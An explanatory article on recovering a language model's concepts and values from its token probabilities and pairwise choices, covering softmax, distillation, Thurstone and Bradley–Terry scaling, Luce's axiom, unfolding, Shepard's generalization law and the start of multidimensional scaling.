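# Recovering a language model's concepts and values from its graded choices

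## What graded alternatives are and what a map of them could show

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a passage of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user normally sees one answer, but the model also gives a probability to every alternative. Researchers can also repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes is preferable, or which of three animals is least like the other two. Both the probabilities and the repeated comparisons yield graded alternatives, which are the options a model did not choose, with either the probability it gave each or the strength of its preferences between pairs.

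For decades, psychologists have used comparable data from people to make maps that place similar things close together and scales that place preferred things higher. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to language models. Researchers still disagree about whether the results describe a model's concepts and values, and how closely they match human ones.

### From logits to probabilities

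A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. All modern language models work this way, according to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025): they compute the logits first and then draw the next token at random, using probabilities that a function called softmax makes out of the logits. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total, which makes the scores add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the formula with one further quantity, the temperature T:

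q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i and q_i is its probability. T is normally 1.

Suppose someone shows a model a blurry photograph and asks it to name the animal. The model answers "wolf". It had assigned a probability of 0.60 to wolf, 0.30 to dog and 0.001 to teapot, with the remaining 0.099 spread over other words. Wolf was twice as probable as dog, and dog was 300 times as probable as teapot. The natural logarithm of such a ratio is the log-odds, measured in nats. It is 0.69 for wolf over dog and 5.70 for dog over teapot. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds equal the differences between the words' logits. The logits have no fixed zero point, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged.

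Temperature divides every logit, and so it divides every log-odds too. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it:

| Temperature | Wolf to dog | Dog to teapot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 90,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Changing the temperature T never changes the order of the options. A researcher who can read the exact probabilities also loses no information, because multiplying the log-odds by T restores their original values. Sampled answers alone give less information and can miss an unlikely option. At a temperature of 1, "teapot" turns up on average once in 1,000 answers, and there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 answers will not contain it.

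Many answers take more than one token, which complicates this arithmetic. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models give to each whole number when a user asks for a random one. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the figure for "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "17". Most models also have separate tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so the probabilities of both must be added. Because temperature acts on the logits at every position, the simple correction by T doesn't work for longer answers, and the researcher must recompute each step.

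### What the unchosen options add

The model would still answer "wolf" if it had put 0.30 on teapot and 0.001 on dog. The probabilities of the unchosen options distinguish the two cases, and in the original case they suggest that the model treats wolves and dogs as much alike. Hinton and his co-authors made this argument about image classifiers, networks that assign pictures to categories. They wrote that such a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still far more likely than mistaking the car for a carrot. In their work on handwritten digits, much of the information lay in the ratios between very small probabilities. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. That difference shows which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Such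 information was later called "dark knowledge", a term that *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits to Hinton's group.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea with distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the full set of probabilities from a large one. The large network made 67 errors on the test digits. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In a further experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability that the large network gave to "3" when looking at other digits. After they adjusted its overall tendency to answer "3", the small network recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

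*Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) suggested that some gains from distillation may arise merely because the large network's probabilities give more weight to some training examples than to others. It proposed checking this by shuffling the probabilities among the wrong answers, which destroys any information about similarity. Weighting could hardly explain the result with the missing 3s, though, because the small network had no examples of a 3 to weight.

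If similarity between categories shapes these probabilities, different networks trained on the same pictures should rank the wrong categories somewhat similarly, and they seem to. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared smaller and larger image classifiers on several sets of pictures. The larger networks spread their probability more evenly over the wrong categories, but networks of both sizes gave broadly similar rankings of how close each wrong category was to the right one.

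Factors other than similarity can also raise the probability of an unchosen option. A language model may favor "dog" partly because it is a common word. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more frequent in ordinary text. Very small probabilities may also contain a lot of noise. Hinton's group pointed out that training barely constrains the lowest logits, so the gap between "dog" and "teapot" is more reliable than a gap between "teapot" and some other absurd answer.

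### Pretrained models and assistants

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and web pages. The resulting base model will continue any kind of document, such as a forum quarrel or a politician's speech. In post-training, or tuning, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a value questionnaire given to a chatbot mainly measures the Assistant's values, just as an interview with a character in a novel would reveal the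 character's opinions and not necessarily the novelist's. The researchers leave open how complete this account is.

Tuning also makes the distribution much narrower. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a model's effective number of next tokens, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. Tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Tuning narrows the range of meaning as well as wording. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had tuned models and their base versions continue from "Once upon a time", and the tuned models produced a much smaller range of stories.

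In Ansari's random-number tests, the tuned model was further than its base model from giving every number an equal chance in all 15 pairs. When the task was to choose a number from 1 to 30 and the reply already began with "Answer:", a tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places.

Tuning sharpens the distribution, as a low temperature does, but it also moves probability between options. Ansari found that base models gave multiples of 10 (excluding the two ends of the range) between 0.92 and 1.12 times the share they would get from an even spread. For tuned models, the figure was between 0.00 and 0.12. Raising the temperature can undo sharpening, but no change of temperature turns one of these patterns into the other. A map drawn from a tuned model's unchosen answers may therefore not match its base model's map.

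Many recent models add a further obstacle because they write out reasoning before they answer. One small Qwen3 model assigned a probability of 0.9997 to the marker that opens this reasoning as its first token, leaving effectively no probability for a number. Ansari had to switch the reasoning off to measure anything.

### Reading probabilities and asking for judgments

In the wolf example, the model's task is to name an animal, and the researcher reads how probable each unchosen answer was. A researcher can also ask for comparisons directly. They might ask how similar a wolf is to a dog on a scale from 1 to 7, or which of wolf, dog and teapot is the odd one out, and repeat this for many pairs or triples of items. One answer contains little information, but hundreds of them show which items tend to go together. The researcher can also get probabilities by counting how often the model picks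 each option or by reading the probability of each permitted reply.

Direct measurement and prompted judgment can give different results for the same model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared them on English grammar and word meaning. To measure directly, one could give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. To get a prompted judgment, one could quote the same words in a question and ask which word is most likely to follow. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but the six models in the study gave different ones. Direct measurement generally revealed at least as much grammatical knowledge as the questions did. The gap between the two methods widened as the question moved further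 from simply predicting the next word. The models were small or early, none newer than GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) still cites the result as its reason for measuring token probabilities directly.

Hu and Levy studied grammar, where the direct measurement is arguably the right one. For values, it is less clear which procedure is better, because stating a judgment is itself something the model does, and people who ask a chatbot for advice receive stated judgments. In practice, access often determines which procedure researchers can use. Companies that keep a model's weights private may also withhold its token probabilities, and then repeated questions are the only source of graded data. Ku and colleagues note that psychologists were in much the same position before they had instruments for observing the brain.

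### Maps of concepts and scales of values

A map of concepts shows how similar they are to each other. Wolf and dog are close together, and teapot is far from both. Researchers can build such a map from similarity ratings, odd-one-out choices or confusions between items, which the psychologist Roger Shepard used. The map does not rank a wolf as better or worse than a dog.

The simplest way to represent preferences is a line with the most preferred outcome at the top. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues showed models two possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, counted the replies, and used the counts to fit a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to prefer. A map with several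 dimensions can show which values tend to occur together. For *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic labeled about 310,000 conversations for the presence of 339 values and compressed the results into four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigor.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want such measurements because a capable system is more dangerous if it has harmful aims. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the threat from AI depends increasingly on its goals and values as it becomes more autonomous. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. A reliable map would let a developer check a new model for unexpected changes before release. It could also expose gaps in the written rules. Anthropic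 has given twelve leading models choices between pairs of values that such rules leave unsettled, and found many cases in which the models diverged.

### Three separate claims

Studies of graded alternatives tend to support one of three claims, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on the others.

The most modest thing a map could show is that the data fit a compact structure, so that a few numbers per item reproduce most of the judgments. This is worth knowing, but compactness is common in language models. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables with a different opening passage in each row, a different continuation in each column, and the model's logits in the cells. Far smaller sets of numbers reproduced these tables closely. The relations between rows largely held even when the researchers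 replaced the continuations with random strings of tokens, so the structure cannot consist only of concepts or values. "Compact" can also mean very different numbers of dimensions. Golowich and colleagues tried approximations with 5 to 500, while a map on paper has two. Anthropic's four value axes capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values that Claude expressed.

A stronger claim is that the structure resembles the human one. To test it, researchers need the same judgments from people and a measure of agreement between the two maps. Ku and his co-authors report that GPT-4's similarity ratings arrange colors much as human ratings do, although the model learned about color largely from text. People who can see wrote that text, so the model could have learned the arrangement from their descriptions. Such agreement is evidence of what a model has learned, but it provides little evidence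 about whether the model processes color as people do.

The most important claim for safety is that the structure belongs to the model and guides its behavior. If so, the same preferences should appear when the question is reworded, and they should predict behavior in other situations. A good fit to the original choices does not show that either is true. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which estimates utilities from models' decisions, acknowledges that its methods describe observable behavior and not the mechanisms that produce it.

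Early tests of this claim have had mixed results. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues found that the preferences of five leading models predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but did not consistently predict their task performance. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes that predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. But when they told the models that good work would bring about one of these outcomes, the models wrote no better for high-ranked outcomes than for low-ranked ones.

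## Turning pairwise choices into a scale

Mazeika and colleagues turned counts of "A" and "B" replies into utilities with a method that goes back to the 1920s. This method and its relatives convert a table of how often a chooser picked each option over each of the others into one number per option. They need the choices to be somewhat inconsistent. Someone who picks a parrot over a pencil in all 100 trials clearly likes the parrot more, but the count doesn't show how much more. If the same person picks the parrot over a hamster 60 times and over a goldfish 90 times, the hamster is presumably closer to the parrot in value than the goldfish is.

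### Thurstone's noisy values

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a thing does not strike an observer in quite the same way every time. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* uses samples of handwriting as an example. The excellence that a judge sees in a sample varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and the judge picks whichever sample looks better at the time. Suppose that these momentary values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the values of the two samples vary independently. The probability of choosing x over y is then

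P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is a sample's average value and σ is its dispersion, the standard deviation of its momentary values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The judge picks x whenever x's momentary value is higher than the other sample's. The difference between two independent normal values is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances, so the formula gives the probability that this difference is above zero.

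Thurstone's complete law also allows the two values to be correlated, since a judge in a generous mood may value both samples more highly. But if every pair had its own correlation, each new pair would add an unknown, and the data could never determine the scale values. Thurstone therefore described five cases. Case I assumes the same correlation for every pair, and Case II extends the law from one judge to a group. Case III sets the correlation to zero, which gives the formula above. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ only slightly, and Case V assumes that they are all equal. The denominator is then the same for every pair, so the probability depends only on the difference between the averages.

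Thurstone recommended Case V for rough measurement and wrote that its assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test". According to *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021), Case V still became the most popular case because it is easy to compute. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has an example of how the assumption can fail. Judges prefer sample B to sample A 71 percent of the time, and C to B equally often. Each sample's dispersion is one and a half times that of the sample before it, so B is one and a half times as far from C as from A. Assuming equal dispersions would wrongly space the three samples evenly.

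Thurstone later applied the law to values, including the seriousness of different offenses, as *The Measurement of Value* discusses. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* used Case V with a group in which each person judged each pair only once, so the spread in the data came largely from disagreement between people. When a researcher asks one language model the same question many times, the spread comes from a single chooser, as in Thurstone's original case.

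### Bradley–Terry scores and Luce's axiom

The Bradley–Terry model produces a similar scale without supposing that values fluctuate. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option has a positive strength γ, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

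P(x over y) = γx / (γx + γy)

If u is the natural logarithm of γ, the log-odds of choosing x over y equal ux − uy. A gap of one nat means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73, wherever the two options lie on the scale.

This is the softmax formula for two options, with u in place of the logit. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one fixed score per option explains the answers to all the questions. Language models compute new logits for every question, so they do not automatically satisfy this assumption.

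In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a principle for choices among any number of options. Luce's choice axiom concerns a set of options and a smaller set within it. To get an option's probability in the smaller set, take its probability in the larger set and divide by the total probability of the options that remain. Luce proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when each option has a fixed strength v and

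P(x from S) = vx / (sum of the strengths of all options in S)

Yellott (1977) sets out the proof's consequences in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to full rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining option.

The formula implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding an option enlarges the sum, which lowers the probability of every existing option by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) illustrates the effect of this assumption. Suppose someone chooses among three options with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, they would choose the first over the second in a direct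 comparison with a probability of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Without IIA, the three probabilities are compatible with any result in that comparison. A researcher can therefore treat a language model's probabilities for a whole list of answers as preferences between pairs only by assuming IIA.

### One example under both models

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with the same probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply, so odds of 2.70 to 1 for each pair give 7.31 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.88. In Thurstone's Case V, distances along the bell curve add up. A probability of 0.73 corresponds to a distance of 0.613, so the distance between A and C is 1.226, and the probability of choosing A over C is Φ(1.226), or 0.89.

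These predictions are hard to tell apart with data. Even if a researcher knew the first two probabilities exactly, they would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C before the gap between the predictions was twice the standard error. Luce published a table of such near-identical predictions in 1959. The models are so similar because they differ only in the shape of the noise. Thurstone's model becomes exactly Luce's if the momentary values follow a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one.

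Quite different models of choice can also give similar probabilities. In Dawkins's 1969 model, each option has a threshold, and the chooser has a level of excitation that changes from moment to moment. If the level exceeds only one option's threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds both, the chooser picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the process starts again. The table gives the probability of choosing A over C under each model.

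| A over B, and B over C | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone Case V | Dawkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.73 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.854 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's large collection of pairwise choices very well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the chooser has fluctuating values, fixed strengths or thresholds.

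Some results would count against all of them. Suppose the chooser preferred A to C with a probability of only 0.55. The Bradley–Terry model and Case V predict that A would win 88 or 89 of 100 comparisons, with a standard error of about 3. Changing the shape of the noise would not explain this result, because in every model where the probability depends only on the difference between two scores, and rises with it, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity. Unequal dispersions and correlations would not explain the result either, because even the complete form of Thurstone's law cannot give a probability below 0.73 here. The chooser may be comparing A with C on different grounds from the other two pairs.

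### Fitting a scale and testing it

Researchers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood. Given a trial set of scores, the model assigns a probability to each choice the chooser made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the scores that maximize it. Only differences between scores matter, so the researcher has to fix one score by convention.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits a Thurstonian model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who said which of two foreign universities they would rather attend for a semester. Six universities made 15 pairs. With Stockholm fixed at 0, Paris scored 0.561 and London 0.982. The difference of 0.421 gives a probability of Φ(0.421), or 0.66, of preferring London to Paris. The observed proportion was also 0.66, counting each student with no preference as half a vote for each university.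 The five free scores reproduce all 15 proportions to within four percentage points, so a single scale summarizes these choices well.

A single scale can also fit badly even when it predicts choices as accurately as possible. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, a chooser picked A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times and A over C 55 times. The best Bradley–Terry scores give probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.68, which are wrong for every pair. But they still identify the more popular option in each pair, so they predict 67 percent of individual choices correctly, and no other method could do better with such an inconsistent chooser. Accuracy also depends heavily on how decisive the chooser is, and even a perfect model of this one could not reach the 94 percent that Zhou and Ackerman found. To find the misfit, the researcher has to compare the predicted probabilities with the observed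 proportions.

If the same pairs appear in both the fitting data and the test data, good predictions may show only that the chooser is consistent from one trial to the next. Holding back entire pairs tests the scale better, because the fitted model must then predict the choice between A and C from comparisons of other pairs.

Measures of fit on the original data can be very misleading. William Revelle's manual for a statistical software package includes an example that fits a Thurstonian model to 100 random rankings, and the fit is nearly perfect. In random rankings, every option beats every other about half the time, so the model gives all the options nearly equal scores and predicts about 0.5 for each pair. Those predictions are close to the data even though there is no preference to measure.

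If an option wins all its comparisons, raising its score always increases the likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its score is infinite. This can easily happen with tuned language models, which often give the same answer every time. Cattelan describes methods that penalize extreme scores, and Mattos and Ramos use a prior that favors moderate scores. Both approaches give finite scores, but the distance between an option that always wins and the rest then depends partly on the penalty or the prior.

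### Cycles

No set of scores can represent a chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three moves the same score and predicts that each has a 50 percent chance of beating either of the others, although the rules determine the winner of every pair.

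A scale requires weak stochastic transitivity. If the chooser picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, then it must also pick A over C more than half the time. A few inconsistent answers don't make a cycle that violates this condition. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) point out in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that IIA implies the condition, so a reliable cycle is evidence against Luce's axiom too.

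Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) shows that a sensible-looking rule can produce cycles of preference. In one example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and those with higher scores have less experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

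Tversky then tried to produce the same pattern with five gambles. They ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, and the students saw the chances only as sectors on a disc. Neighboring gambles had such similar chances that Tversky expected students to choose between them by payoff, and to consider the chances only when they differed clearly. Eight of 18 students showed signs of this in a first session and later compared every pair 20 times. One student chose each gamble over the one with the next lower payoff 75 to 85 percent of the time, but chose the gamble with the lowest payoff over the one with the highest 85 percent of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. Since Tversky had designed the gambles to provoke cycles and selected students who were prone to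 them, the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. Earlier studies of preferences had found no significant violations.

Pooled data can also contain a cycle even when no individual chooser's preferences do. If a third of choosers rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A researcher who averages a language model's answers over several prompts could get a cycle in the same way if the prompts lead to different rankings.

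### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to IIA concerns a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. IIA requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1, and the commuter presumably has no preference between the buses, so all three options must have a probability of one third. Adding the blue bus therefore lowers the chance of driving from a half to a third. It seems much more likely that the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

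Luce's formula gives a more plausible result if every option has the same number of copies. Yellott imagines offering someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then several identical servings of each. The formula gives coffee the same total probability in both cases. The problem arises when some options have close substitutes and others don't, which could easily happen with a language model's answers. If a model can call an animal either a "dog" or a "hound", adding "hound" as an option may lower the probability of "dog" without changing that of "wolf".

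Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972) instead treats each option as a collection of features, or aspects. The chooser selects an aspect with a probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. As a result, similar options compete mainly with each other. Suppose that being a car and being a bus each have a weight of 1, while being red and being blue each have a weight of 0.02. If the commuter can choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, the probability of driving is 1/2.04, or 0.49, and the probability of taking each bus is 0.255.

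Adding a similar option can even change which option is most likely to be chosen. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) works through an example from the economist Gerard Debreu, in which someone slightly prefers a Beethoven recording to a Debussy recording. If a second, equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony is added, the two Beethoven recordings divide the choices that went to the first, and the Debussy becomes the most likely choice of the three. Luce's formula cannot explain this reversal with a fixed score for each recording. Thurstone's complete law could, if the momentary values of the two Beethoven recordings rose and fell together, but Case V could not.

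Kohli and Jedidi show that Luce's formula is the special case of elimination by aspects in which each option has a single aspect of its own. IIA is therefore most plausible when the options have nothing relevant in common. Elimination by aspects is little used in practice, which they attribute partly to its distance from the usual assumption that people maximize utility.

Pairwise choices alone cannot show whether adding an option changes the odds, so a direct test of IIA needs sets of different sizes. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that Luce's original axiom concerns every possible set, which is more than most experiments or surveys can cover. Ten options already form 1,013 sets of two or more. Seshadri and colleagues made testing more practical with a model in which each option can raise or lower the appeal of each other option. They fitted this model and Luce's to two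 widely used collections of human choices. In both, the extra flexibility increased the likelihood by more than chance would explain, and they strongly rejected IIA.

### Unfolding

The methods so far give each option a single value that applies to every chooser. The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed an alternative for cases where people want different amounts of something, such as heat or risk. Tversky (1992) describes it in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher. Each chooser has an ideal point in the same space as the options and prefers the option closer to it. Coombs worked from the order of people's preferences because he thought the assumptions behind Thurstone's probabilities were too strong and largely impossible to verify.

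Suppose three political candidates stand on a line from left to right. A voter on the far left ranks them left, center, right, and a voter on the far right ranks them in reverse. Voters near the middle put the center candidate first. Nobody can put the center candidate last, because no point on the line is closer to both of the other candidates than to the center one. That rules out two of the six possible rankings. A researcher who doesn't know the candidates' positions can therefore look for an arrangement that allows all the rankings the voters gave, a method Coombs called unfolding.

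Even a single ranking, which contains no numbers, gives some information about distances. Suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, are placed in that order from left to right, and a voter ranks them B, C, D, A. The voter prefers B to C, so must be to the left of the midpoint between B and C. The voter also prefers D to A, so must be to the right of the midpoint between A and D. Both can be true only if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D.

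The same idea works in more than one dimension. Clyde Coombs and Lolagene Coombs, a demographer, used unfolding to study how many children people in different countries wanted. An ideal number of children and an ideal balance between boys and girls described people's preferences better than separate ideal numbers of boys and girls. The choices helped identify the dimensions as well as people's positions on them.

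Unfolding needs several choosers with different preferences, because many arrangements of the options will fit a single chooser's ranking. A language model with stable preferences supplies only one ideal point. To build a map this way, a researcher would have to compare different models or ask one model to answer as different characters.

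## Turning similarities and confusions into a map

A single person or model can supply enough similarity judgments for a whole map, whereas unfolding requires many choosers. This is because each similarity judgment concerns the distance between two items, not the position of the chooser. Ratings and odd-one-out choices both work, but the data most like a language model's unchosen answers are confusions, in which someone calls one item by another's name.

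### Distances from confusions

Suppose a model names the animals in blurry photographs. When a photograph shows a wolf, the model answers "wolf" with probability 0.80 and "dog" with probability 0.15. When it shows a dog, the model answers "dog" with probability 0.70 and "wolf" with probability 0.20. These raw rates are a poor measure of similarity because the model may favor one word whatever the photograph shows.

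Shepard and Luce developed a model of choice that separates similarity from this kind of bias. It gives the probability of answering j when the item is i as

p(j|i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here b_j is the chooser's general bias toward response j, and s_ij is the similarity between item i and response j. Similarity is the same in both directions, and every item has a similarity of 1 to itself. This is Luce's formula for choices among several options, with each response's strength equal to its bias times its similarity to the item.

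The ratio p(j|i)/p(i|i) equals s_ij × b_j/b_i, because the two probabilities have the same denominator. The ratio p(i|j)/p(j|j) equals s_ij × b_i/b_j. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the biases and leaves the square of the similarity, so

s_ij = √( p(j|i) p(i|j) / (p(i|i) p(j|j)) )

For the wolf and the dog, this is the square root of (0.15 × 0.20)/(0.80 × 0.70), or 0.23. Suppose a change in the prompt doubles the model's odds of answering "dog". On wolf photographs, the probabilities become 0.70 for "wolf" and 0.26 for "dog". On dog photographs, they become 0.82 for "dog" and 0.12 for "wolf". The model now calls wolves dogs much more often, but the similarity is still 0.23.

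In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), Shepard assumed that the probability of confusing two items decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them. On that assumption, the distance here is 1.46, the negative natural logarithm of the similarity. It is also the average of two log-odds, 1.67 nats for "wolf" over "dog" on wolf photographs and 1.25 nats for "dog" over "wolf" on dog photographs. If each answer is a single token, a higher temperature divides every distance by the same number, so the map shrinks but keeps its shape.

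The formula returns a distance even when the choice model is wrong. One way to check the model is to compare confusions among any three items, such as a wolf, a dog and a fox. If the model is right, the probability of calling a wolf a dog, times that of calling a dog a fox, times that of calling a fox a wolf, equals the product for the reverse confusions (wolf as fox, fox as dog, dog as wolf). *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* (De Soete, 1984) applied such tests to ten published tables of confusions and found systematic violations of the model.

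If a model never calls a wolf a teapot in a sample of answers, the estimated distance between the two concepts is infinite. Using the model's exact probabilities avoids this, but the logarithm gives a lot of influence to the smallest and noisiest probabilities.

### Shepard's law of generalization

In 1987 Shepard proposed that the same exponential curve describes generalization, or treating a new item like a familiar one. He intended the law to hold for any intelligent organism and derived it from an argument about what such an organism should expect. Shepard and Kannappan summarize the argument in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*.

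Suppose someone eats an unfamiliar berry and becomes ill. Other berries of the same kind are presumably poisonous too, but the person doesn't know how far the kind extends. Shepard represents the kind as a region of unknown size and position that includes the first berry. If berries vary along a line and the region has a length of 4, the region has a three in four chance of also including a berry at a distance of 1, and no chance of including one at a distance of 4. For a region of fixed length, this chance falls linearly with distance, but averaging over regions of many lengths gives a curve. If the lengths of kinds in general follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m, the probability that a berry at distance d is poisonous is exactly exp(−d/m). Shepard and Kannappan report that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve.

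Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple items such as colors, shapes and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on 605,019 judgments of photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had an enzyme with a made-up name, and rated how likely the animal in the other picture was to have it too. The mapping method assumed only that similarity falls with distance, so it did not fix the shape of the curve in advance. An exponential curve fitted very well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. For the similarity ratings, however, a quadratic curve and a still more flexible one lay close to the exponential, so the data are stronger evidence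 against a straight line than for the exponential in particular.

Other curves have sometimes fit better. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), people developed shared descriptions of abstract figures called tangrams and then described new tangrams. A quadratic curve best related the similarity of the descriptions to the visual similarity of the figures, possibly because the figures are so ambiguous.

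For confusions, the main alternative to the exponential curve is a Gaussian, in which similarity equals exp(−d²). Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, reanalyzed an experiment in which two listeners identified eight sounds by their loudness. In the condition where payoffs encouraged biased answers, changing from the exponential to the Gaussian reduced a measure of misfit from 289 to 22 for one listener and from 246 to 20 for the other. Nosofsky noted that the exponential fit better when people were still learning the correct responses, and the Gaussian when they were well practiced. Replying later to a critic, Nosofsky offered an explanation in Thurstone's style. If impressions vary, each item is a cloud of points, and Shepard's exponential may apply to the individual points and not to the centers of the clouds.

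The choice of curve affects the map. If one pair of items has a similarity of 0.23 and another has a similarity of 0.01, the second pair is 3.1 times as far apart as the first under the exponential curve, but only 1.8 times as far apart under the Gaussian curve. Nobody knows in advance which curve suits a language model's unchosen answers, so researchers should check whether their conclusions hold under both.

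Distance also needs a definition when items differ in several respects. Shepard found that straight-line distance suits properties that people perceive together, such as the lightness and saturation of a color. Adding the differences works better for properties that people can easily separate, such as size and orientation. Two items that differ by 3 in one respect and 4 in another are 5 apart in a straight line and 7 apart when the differences are added.

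### Classical multidimensional scaling

Once there is a distance for every pair of items, multidimensional scaling (MDS) looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match those values. Ku and colleagues include it among the tools cognitive science can offer for studying language models. The psychologist Warren Torgerson developed the oldest version, classical MDS, in 1952. Van der Klis and Tellings (2020), who use such maps to compare languages, explain its steps in *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling*.

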